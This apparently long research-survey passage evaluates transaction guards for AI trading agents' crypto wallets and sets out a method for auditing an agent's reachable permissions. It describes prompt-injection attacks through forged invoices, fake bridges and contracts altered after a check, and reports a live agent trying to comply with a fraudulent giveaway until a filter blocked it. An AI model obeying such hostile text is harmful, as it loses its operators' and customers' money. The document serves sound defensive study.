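In all nine attacks that succeeded against the full system, the agent made 20 to 30 swaps on an exchange that underpaid slightly, losing about 1.8 per cent per swap. Each loss was within the 3 per cent limit, so no check on a single transaction could have blocked it. The budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 a session, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. The saving looks modest because the attack was short, but an unguarded agent would have kept losing money for as long as it traded.

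The budget resets with each session, so its usefulness depends on how long a session lasts. An operator who starts a new session every day for 30 days could lose $150,000 in total. Adding the earlier trading policy's cap of $10,000 a day would limit the loss to about $300 a day, plus the $25 that Ghosh's rule permits on each transaction.

A loss budget also blocks legitimate transactions, because ordinary fees and price effects count towards it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random legitimate transactions, and the guard passed 183 of the 200. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, which occurred in three sessions after 23 to 31 transactions. Another four refusals were large trades that moved the market price, and the remaining four transactions would have failed anyway. Only 155 passed when he did not keep the simulated market's prices in line with the guard's price source. He suggests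 scaling the budget with trading volume.

In the main test, the guard refused three legitimate trades, all swaps of $100,000 to $117,000 that cost 2.2 to 2.6 per cent. At that size, the price band lowers the effective limit from 3 per cent to about 2.05 per cent. The refusal rate in real use may be higher than 2.5 per cent, because ordinary trading on a blockchain could also move prices enough to cancel an honest swap. Ghosh did not measure how often this would happen.

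The checks add little cost or delay. They added a median of about 41,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation, an increase of 46 per cent over the same transactions without the guard. The percentage would be lower for larger transactions. With ether at $2,500, the extra gas costs between $0.10 and $3.08, depending on how busy the network is. The guard's decision took a median of 0.16 seconds.

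### Review by a second model

Ghosh also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the task and the decoded transactions for 60 attacks and 60 legitimate tasks, and had it allow or deny each one. The model prevented 35 of the 60 attacks, compared with 56 for the full system. When he added the simulated effects, it again prevented 35, but not the same 35. There were five cases of each attack, and the checks differed most on these:

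| Attack | Fixed list | Model | Model with simulation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker's address | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Exchange that quotes a fair price but underpays | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap with no minimum, exploited by another trader | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Exchange whose code changes after the check | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token whose fee rises after the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
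| Deposit in a fake bridge between blockchains | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Repeated small losses | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simulation helped the model recognise the exchange that underpaid and raised the number of legitimate tasks the model allowed from 51 to 59. But the model approved the exchange with changeable code in all five cases with the simulation, compared with two of five without it. The simulation ran before the code changed, so it showed a fair trade. Ghosh considers this his central finding about oversight of agents. The mechanism is plausible, but only three cases changed, too few to rule out chance.

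The model was the only check that flagged a risk before anything had gone wrong. Without the simulation, it denied every large swap with no minimum price, including the five that turned out to be harmless. It is therefore a useful addition to rules on effects but a poor replacement for them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a similar division. It places hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and uses thresholds, signed logs and referral to a person for questions of meaning.

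A separate test also favours combining rules with a model. In *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, Yao, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) built 18,000 pairs of a user's request and a proposed transaction from real activity on three financial services. They altered many of the transactions, for instance by substituting a token or lowering the minimum amount the user would receive. Fixed rules alone judged 44 to 83 per cent of the pairs correctly, depending on the service, and GPT-4o with a single prompt judged 61 to 69 per cent correctly. Their own system, Arbiter, judged between 96 and almost 100 per cent correctly. It uses rules to check addresses and numbers and a model to judge questions of meaning, and a failed critical rule overrides all other results.

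Three quarters of the pairs contain a violation, so a program that rejected everything would be right 75 per cent of the time on the full set. GPT-4o therefore scored very poorly, although it is a much older model than the one Ghosh used. Arbiter's own results also call for caution, because employees of the company Navalabs built both the system and the dataset, and they created each violation by making a single deliberate change. They also compared requests with proposed transactions without executing them, so the results don't cover changes that happen after the check.

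### Twenty runs with real agents

In a smaller experiment, Ghosh had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku, operate the wallet themselves. Each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained hostile text. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a promotion for a fake exchange, and neither paid a bogus fee. Opus 5.5 also declined a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership. Haiku reported trying to go along with both, but a safety filter blocked the attempts before they reached the guard.

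Both models proposed a deposit into the fake bridge, and the guard refused both. These were the only harmful proposals from a live agent that the guard stopped in the experiment. The agents also had information that they were on a test chain, which may have made their proposals more cautious than they would be in real use.

The guard refused the deposit in the fake bridge because money left the account and nothing came back in the same transaction. The same is true of a deposit in a real bridge, so this check cannot distinguish the two. An operator who wants to use bridges therefore has to approve particular ones, and a misled agent can then lose money if somebody has put a fake bridge on the approved list.

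### What the guarantee depends on

Ghosh designed the guard, the attacks and the tests himself, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation. He reran all 1,300 combinations of scenario and defence and got identical results, which shows that the software is consistent, but not that the guard would work against other people's attacks. Three of his 14 kinds of attack deliberately probe the guard's weak points, including one that exploits the error in his first draft, but he devised those too. He has released the code and logs, and suggests testing the guard on attacks written by people who have never seen it.

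The proof also assumes that the stated prices are right to within 0.5 per cent. The prices from Ghosh's source never changed during a test, but the price of ether can move by more than 0.5 per cent in an hour. If the source is wrong or out of date, the guard may refuse fair trades or approve bad ones, and the proof does not protect against this. The proof also assumes that the main tokens report balances correctly.

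The agent must not be able to sign without the guard. The test account has an ordinary execution function with none of the checks, which an agent that held the key could call. Alqithami describes a stricter arrangement, in which a separate program evaluates each proposal and issues a signed decision, and the signing service verifies that decision before releasing a signature. The most dangerous kind of failure, in his view, is an attacker compromising the agent, the policy program and the signer together, for example because they share credentials or run in the same environment. Putting Ghosh's guard on the agent's own server would make that more likely. Under Ethereum's draft standard ERC-8196, the wallet itself would refuse any transaction that lacks cryptographic proof that it complies with the owner's policy.

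The post-conditions do not cover some effects. The account does not track collectibles, and during execution it checks allowances only for spenders the guard has already seen. If a contract sends ether to another address during the transaction, that address is checked against the approved payees only in the simulation. False data about the chain could therefore hide these effects, although the limits on the main balances would still hold.

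Signed messages that somebody else submits later are a larger gap, because they never pass through the guard. Ordinary wallets offer little help. Hu and colleagues found that 34 of the 39 products failed to warn properly about messages that offered collectibles for far less than they were worth. Twelve still let users sign messages shown only as an unreadable string, without warning them. A contract account gives the operator another option, because other contracts have to call the account's code to check whether a signed message is valid. That code could reject every message signed with the agent's key, but the agent then could not use services that rely on such messages.

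### Other transaction guards

*TxT* (2023) proposed protecting previews against later changes before Ghosh's paper did. It set out the exact conditions under which a transaction will repeat its previewed outcome, so that a user could confirm that outcome in advance. It reports preventing the exploitation of more than twice as many vulnerabilities as existing tools combined. Ghosh adds a method for deriving minimum results from a policy for the whole account and a proof that these minimums are enough.

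*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that an attacker may control the server that prepares a withdrawal. A separate authority has the customer confirm the recipient, amount, maximum fee and other details, then signs a record of them. Independent software decodes the proposed transaction, compares its effects with the record and holds it if any effect is unknown or ambiguous. This would stop a payment to a forged address the customer never confirmed. But a person must confirm each withdrawal, so the method suits occasional large payments better than an agent that trades all day.

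*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) adds a layer between a trading agent's strategy and the software that places its orders. This layer can reduce an order instead of refusing it, and it tightens its limits when an injection alarm goes off or the agent's tools come from a doubtful source. *DeepTx* (2025) extracts a simulated transaction's effects and details such as the URL of the web page that requested it, then has a language model assess them. That design could have the same problem as in Ghosh's test, since the model would be given a clean result from before the change.

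*LivePI* (2026) tested a set of rules for agents built on OpenClaw, in environments that included cryptocurrency wallets, email and private files. After its designers added seven rules for those environments, such as reviewing or blocking access to wallet credentials, no attack succeeded, and the agents' ordinary work was hardly affected. But the designers wrote the rules knowing which resources the attacks would target, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would stop an attack they had not foreseen. Ghosh's fixed list also had a perfect record until somebody changed the conditions at an approved contract.

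## Auditing the links between an agent's permissions

A trading policy that caps an agent's losses at $9,000 protects the company only if the agent has no other route to the company's money. Neither the policy nor a check on each transaction can rule out such a route, because both apply to one account and the route may run through a server, a contract or another program. Finding it requires examining everything the agent is connected to.

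A linkage audit maps an agent's links and works out its reach, which is everything a party can bring about by following links from what it already controls. The term is not established, but permission reviews and attack-path analysis are similar. In a permission review, an administrator checks whether each account on a list still needs its rights. This catches a former employee's login but misses chains that run through several accounts, because each account is checked separately. In attack-path analysis, security staff trace the steps an intruder could take from a first foothold to something valuable. A linkage audit uses the same method but includes links that an ordinary office network lacks, such as token allowances. It can also trace paths that start with text the agent will read, without a break-in.

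Aragon's commercial service *Permissions Audit for Protocols* comes close to such an audit for blockchain services, since it maps how roles, permissions and control paths relate. The underlying problem is older than blockchains. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gave a method for checking whether an opponent could pass data improperly through a network of computers that inspectors had approved individually.

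### Drawing the map and computing reach

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the accounts, keys, roles, allowances, message channels and servers that the agent uses, and those that have power over it.
2. For each link, record what a party needs in order to use it and what the party then gains.
3. Start with what an attacker already controls. Add everything that this makes reachable, and repeat until a round adds nothing new.
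4. Add up the money within reach. Then remove links, one at a time or together, and recompute.

Message channels are easy to overlook because auditors often don't think of them as permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can flow. A tool appears in both, because the agent needs permission to call it and then reads the text it returns. An auditor who lists only keys and roles draws only the first graph and misses the routes by which a stranger's text can influence what the agent signs.

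Step 3 has a compact mathematical form. Write each link as a pair (*P*, *q*), where *P* is the set of things a party needs and *q* is what it gains. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is what the attacker controls at the start, then

*R*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *R*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ {*q* : some link (*P*, *q*) has *P* ⊆ *R*<sub>*i*</sub>}.

The set can only grow, so with *n* items on the list the calculation stops after at most *n* rounds. The order in which the auditor considers the links does not affect the result.

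### A worked example

Suppose the company runs its trading agent on a server and gives the agent a tool for reading files there. An engineer has stored two private keys on the same server. One of them, the operator key, can upgrade a contract, which means replacing its code. That contract has an allowance to take $250,000 from an account of customer deposits. Both keys also belong to signers of a $2 million treasury, which pays out when two of its three signers agree.

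| Link | What a party needs | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Message channel | Text that the agent reads | The agent's tool calls |
| Trading permission | The agent's tool calls | Up to $9,000 |
| File tool | The agent's tool calls | The files on the server |
| Stored keys | The files on the server | The operator key and the second key |
| Upgrade right | The operator key | The contract's code |
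| Allowance | The contract's code | $250,000 of customer deposits |
| Treasury rule | Any two of the three signers' keys | $2 million |

The attacker starts with the ability to write text the agent reads, and a cautious auditor assumes the agent will obey it. The first round adds the agent's tool calls. The second adds the trading permission and the files on the server, and the third adds both keys. In the fourth round, the operator key gives control of the contract's code, and the two keys together release the treasury's $2 million. The fifth adds the customer deposits. The token's contract grants the allowance to an address, and that address stays the same when the code behind it changes, so the attacker's new code can use the allowance. A sixth round adds nothing, so the attacker can reach $9,000 + $250,000 + $2,000,000, or $2,259,000.

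The three amounts can be added only because they are separate balances. If the allowance were over the treasury's own tokens, the total would be $2,009,000, and revoking the allowance would not lower it while both keys remained on the server. The auditor should also count an allowance at no more than the balance it draws on, and update the figure when that balance grows.

### Why two signatures need an "and" step

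A simple path search marks a point as reachable if a link leads to it from any point already marked. This works for the operator key and the contract but fails for the treasury, which requires two signers' keys. If the map has an arrow from each signer's key to the treasury, the search counts the treasury's $2 million as soon as the attacker has one key. If the company moved the second key off the server, the search would still return a total of $2,259,000, although the attacker could take only $259,000. If the map omits these arrows, the search returns $259,000 even when both keys are on the server and the attacker can empty the treasury.

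The map therefore has to record that the treasury needs one key *and* another. In the formula above, *P* contains both keys, and the attacker can't use the link without both. A two-of-three rule becomes three such links, one for each pair of signers. A five-of-nine rule would need 126, so software can more easily count the signers' keys the attacker can reach and mark the treasury as reachable once there are five.

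Rules that require several parents to delegate authority, or *k* of *n* signatures, are easily left out. *VERA* (2026), a method for revoking authority among AI agents, treats an agent as authorised if any one path of delegations leads to it, and notes that such rules need a different treatment.

### Choosing which links to remove

*VERA* defines the effect of a revocation as what was reachable before it minus what is reachable afterwards. The same subtraction works for a map with "and" steps, and for the company's server it gives these results:

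| Change | Reach of a hostile text afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | $2,259,000 |
| Revoke the allowance | $2,009,000 |
| Move only the second key off the server | $259,000 |
| Move only the operator key off the server | $9,000 |
| Move both keys off the server | $9,000 |
| Remove the agent's file tool | $9,000 |

An administrator who looked only at token allowances would revoke the $250,000 one and leave 89 per cent of the reach in place.

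The last three changes give the same figure, but they are not equally safe. If the company moves only the operator key, an attacker can still obtain one of the two signatures the treasury requires, and a leak from the third signer would supply the other. If the company only removes the file tool, an intruder who breaks into the server another way still finds both keys. The auditor should therefore run the calculation from several starting points, such as a hostile text, a stolen employee login and a break-in at a supplier.

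A moved key also has to go somewhere the agent cannot use it. Moving it to a service that signs whatever the agent requests would leave the agent's reach unchanged. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a custodian first checks that a request is within the agent's permissions. The agent's reach also stays the same if the agent can still read a backup of the old server that contains both keys.

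### Can an audit always find the answer?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every set of access rules, who might eventually gain a given right.

They described a system's permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists rights, such as reading or owning a file. Commands can add or delete rights, and create or destroy rows and columns. A command may require several rights at once before it runs, like the treasury's "and" condition. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that did not have it before.

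The proof builds a set of access rules that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The table stores the machine's memory, the commands perform its steps, and a certain right appears in a new cell only if the program finishes. The memory never runs out because commands can keep creating rows and columns. A method that settled the safety question for every system could therefore be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do.

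The theorem doesn't rule out audits of particular systems. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that the question may still be answerable for one system or a whole class of systems. They gave a method for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they called this class "not terribly realistic".

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. They also found its definition of safety awkward. Under that definition, an owner who cancels a colleague's right to read a file and later restores it has caused a leak, because the right was absent just before it returned. They prefer to compare with the starting state and ask whether a particular user could gain a particular right to a particular object. An auditor needs to answer this question, but they show that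 it is also undecidable in general.

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, found a fast way to decide whether a right can spread in a more restricted system, which became known as the take-grant model. In this model, a graph shows who has which rights over whom. A party with the "take" right over another can acquire the other's rights, and a party with the "grant" right can give the other its own. Parties can also give up rights and create any number of new objects. Even so, the time needed for the decision grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* presents the two 1976 results together and notes that later models explored the boundary between them.

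Jones and colleagues warned that simple rules can interact in extremely complex ways, and their model illustrates this. Suppose an agent, X, may take rights from a subordinate agent, Y, while Y has no rights over X. Rights can still pass from X to Y. Y can create a shared object, and X can take from Y the right to put things in it. X can then place its own right to use a wallet in the object, where Y can pick it up. If hostile text misleads both agents into taking these steps, Y can gain the use of X's wallet.

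The take-grant model as it stands has no rule that requires two parties to sign, so it cannot represent the treasury. The reach calculation can, and it always finishes because its list of items is fixed. The fixed list also means that the calculation leaves out accounts, agents or allowances created later. An auditor can partly make up for this by assuming the worst about any power to create or grant. For example, if an agent may set allowances on an account without limit, the account's whole balance belongs in the agent's reach.

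The calculation also never removes anything from the attacker's reach, even though using one permission might mean giving up another. This usually errs on the side of caution. But it can miss a link that becomes usable only when something is removed, such as a withdrawal that works only while a guard is switched off. The map should therefore list the power to switch off the guard as a separate item.

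### Permissions that change while the agent works

An audit is accurate only for the day it is done, since afterward a customer may grant a new allowance, a developer may connect a tool, or a stranger may send a wallet a membership token that unlocks more powers. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore models agent authority as a graph that changes during operation with each delegation, change of context and access request.

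The number of possible links grows quickly as agents are added. *ResidualAuth* (2026) counts *N*<sup>2</sup> possible delegations of one right among *N* agents below the original owner, because each agent could receive the right from the owner or from any other agent. With twenty agents, each right has 400 possible delegations.

A list of who currently holds a permission is not enough to predict the effect of revoking it. Suppose agents A and B can both spend from an account. If the owner authorised them separately, B can still spend after the owner cancels A's permission. If B received its permission from A, cancelling A's should also stop B. The list of authorised agents is the same in both cases, so an auditor also has to record who granted each permission.

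Regular snapshots can miss a permission that exists only briefly. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a command grants a user the right to read a file and removes it before finishing. The table of permissions looks the same before and after, although the user has had access to the file. On a blockchain, a transaction can likewise appoint an administrator, use the role and revoke it within the same block. An auditor has to examine the history of changes to find such cases.

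Revocation also takes time to have effect outside the blockchain, where services often accept a credential until it expires. *VERA* suggests planning for the number of actions an agent can still take in the meantime, calculated as its actions per second multiplied by the sum of the credential's lifetime and the delay before other services learn of the change, both in seconds. For example, an agent that makes two requests a second could make another 130 if its credential lasts 60 seconds and the delay is 5 seconds.

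A company can have software recompute an agent's reach whenever the ledger records a new allowance, signer or contract owner. Changes to the agent's tools need a different trigger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's definition and declares the permissions it requires, so a new version could prompt a new audit. Some changes, such as an engineer copying a key to a server, produce no signal, and the company has to repeat the audit on a schedule to catch them.

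### Allowances and ERC-8004 entries as evidence

Public evidence is best for token allowances, because the token's contract enforces the number that the auditor reads. A contract usually cannot list everyone who has an allowance from an account, so the auditor searches the ledger's past approvals for the spenders' addresses and then queries the current allowance for each. This method does not find signed approvals that nobody has submitted yet, and it does not show who controls a spender's key.

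ERC-8004 entries are weaker evidence because many contain too little information to begin an audit. Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026, and sorted them by whether they led to a valid registration file with at least one service endpoint (a network address for the agent).

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
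| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file with an endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Those percentages amount to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7 per cent of the total. The abstract calls the endpoints "live", but the classification in the body of the paper counts services that a file declares. Some of these may no longer respond, so the share of working agents could be even lower.

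A smaller dataset shows the same pattern among the earliest entries. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, collected the first 10,000 registrations on Ethereum, made within eight hours on 29 January. Only 2,144 linked to a file, and Liu could retrieve and read 72 of those files. By the time he went to archive the 72, two had disappeared from their servers.

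Ownership records are public and can reveal links between agents. Ten owners held 51.4 per cent of the agents in Liu's dataset, and anyone who obtained one of those owners' keys could change every entry that owner controls. But a common owner does not prove that one party runs all the agents. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the Nookplot platform had received 6,975 identity tokens at registration and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another project, Olas, kept 605 tokens in a shared contract, each linked to a different service. An auditor can use shared ownership as a lead, but needs other evidence to establish who operates the agents.

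A registration file can list the agent's entries on other blockchains, but nobody verifies these claims. The standard's first draft similarly left users to check that an entry's web domain belonged to the agent, according to Ethereum's text of August 2025.

The reputation scores are even less useful. The contract blocks an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but they can do so from another address. The median cost per rating is 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BSC and Base. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordination by parties using many addresses among 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BSC and 90.6 per cent on Base. The ratings also have no common scale, so a single extreme value could lower the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero. The standard's designers expected other services to filter the ratings, but those services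 would have to use the same unreliable records. Even honest ratings would describe the quality of an agent's work, not its access to a treasury key.

### What an ERC-8126 score covers

*ERC-8126* is closer to a security review. It requires verification companies to check five things about an agent with an ERC-8004 entry, as far as the registration file lists them: a token contract, the agent's image, its contract code, its web address and its wallet. Each check gives a risk score from 0 to 100. To check the wallet, the company must confirm that the wallet has a transaction history and look it up in databases of known threats.

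None of the required checks covers token allowances, administrator roles or where keys are stored. The company's trading agent could therefore receive a good score even though hostile text could be used to reach $2,259,000. The verifier also doesn't review contracts that the file leaves out, so the agent's owner partly decides what is reviewed.

The overall score is the plain average of the checks that apply, which can hide a serious result. If four checks give 0 and the fifth gives 100, the average is 20, which is "Low Risk" under the standard. Averaging would be a bad way to combine results in a linkage audit, because an attacker needs only one open route.

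Only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed findings. An outsider gets the score and a cryptographic proof that the verification took place. Verifiers may also post scores to ERC-8004's validation registry, where one exists. *ERC-8126* cautions that a score reflects technical checks at one point in time and does not guarantee what the agent will do later. An auditor can still use the code and website checks to judge how easily an attacker could gain initial access.

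### Agent logs

Logs can record links that the ledger does not. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a common design for these logs at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that he cannot cancel. His own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part, and without linked records he cannot tell which was at fault.

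The design has four types of record. Interaction records contain users' requests and approvals, and conversations between agents. Action records describe what happened at the service that carried out a request. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and within what limits. Authorisation transition records list each grant, extension, revocation and expiry, so an auditor can reconstruct which permissions were in force at any moment. A shared identifier links all the records from one task.

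In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the services that an agent calls keep records too, because the agent's own log can be useful but cannot prove to an outsider that nobody altered or omitted anything. An append-only public log can also show that a record existed at a certain time. The design does not cover a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

Such logs also omit links that nobody has used yet, even though those links can extend the agent's reach. If the agent has never opened the files containing the two keys, those files will not appear in any action record. The logs are more useful for finding gaps in a map of the links. If they record an action that should have been impossible according to the map, the auditor has missed a link.

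These logs also have no standard form. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and its 7 September 2026 version leaves the record formats to future work. According to the draft's history, the IETF declined a request for a meeting on the subject on 6 July. The design is for reviewing actions after they happen, so a company that wants to block an action needs other tools.

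### Links that the ledger does not record

The most expensive mistake in the example is invisible on the blockchain. The ledger lists three treasury signers with different addresses, which looks sound, but it does not record that two of the keys are on one server or that an agent can read that server's files. An outside auditor working only from public data would find the agent's trading permission and report a reach of $9,000, the same figure as after the repair.

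Other links include an email account that can reset a password, an administrator's login at a cloud company, and an employee who looks after two signers' keys. A social media account may control a wallet because of a rule in another party's service. The auditor needs the company's cooperation to find such links. He can search the servers for stored keys, list who may log in to each server, and ask each signer separately where they keep their keys and backups. If the company agrees, he can also switch off a server and see which signers can no longer sign. This test reveals keys that depend on the server, but not extra copies stored there.

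Some links will remain uncertain, for example when an engineer believes he deleted a key but cannot prove it. The auditor can calculate the reach with and without the uncertain links and report both figures. From a result of "$9,000, or $2,259,000 if the old keys are still on the server", the company can see what to check next, which it could not see from a single average or score.

### Who should see the map

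Customers and lenders have good reason to want an audit's results, since an agent may be able to gain access to their money. But a complete map of the links between permissions shows an attacker which server to break into and which employee to deceive. Publishing the map after the company has fixed the weaknesses is safer, though even an outdated map shows how the company organises its systems and who works on them.

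Even if a company publishes only the total, outsiders can sometimes work out what the agent could reach. Suppose the published reach falls from $2,259,000 to $2,009,000 on the day the ledger shows that a $250,000 allowance was cancelled. Anyone can infer that the agent had a route to the contract that held the allowance. The remaining amount is close to the treasury's public balance of $2 million, so they can also guess the other target. A safer option is to publish a statement such as "below $10,000" once that is true, with the date and the auditor's name. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, because they cannot check the map themselves.

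Audit logs raise similar problems. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the identifier linking a task's records also lets the services involved track a user's activity from one service to another. A public log entry that contains only a cryptographic fingerprint of a record still reveals that an interaction took place and when. The chain of records can show outsiders which agents took part and how a company divides up its work, and attackers already use similar data from other systems for reconnaissance. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, or using a different identifier with each service.

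The auditor's copy of the map also needs protection, because a firm that keeps maps for many clients is an attractive target. Any login the auditor was given to inspect a server is another link until the client cancels it.
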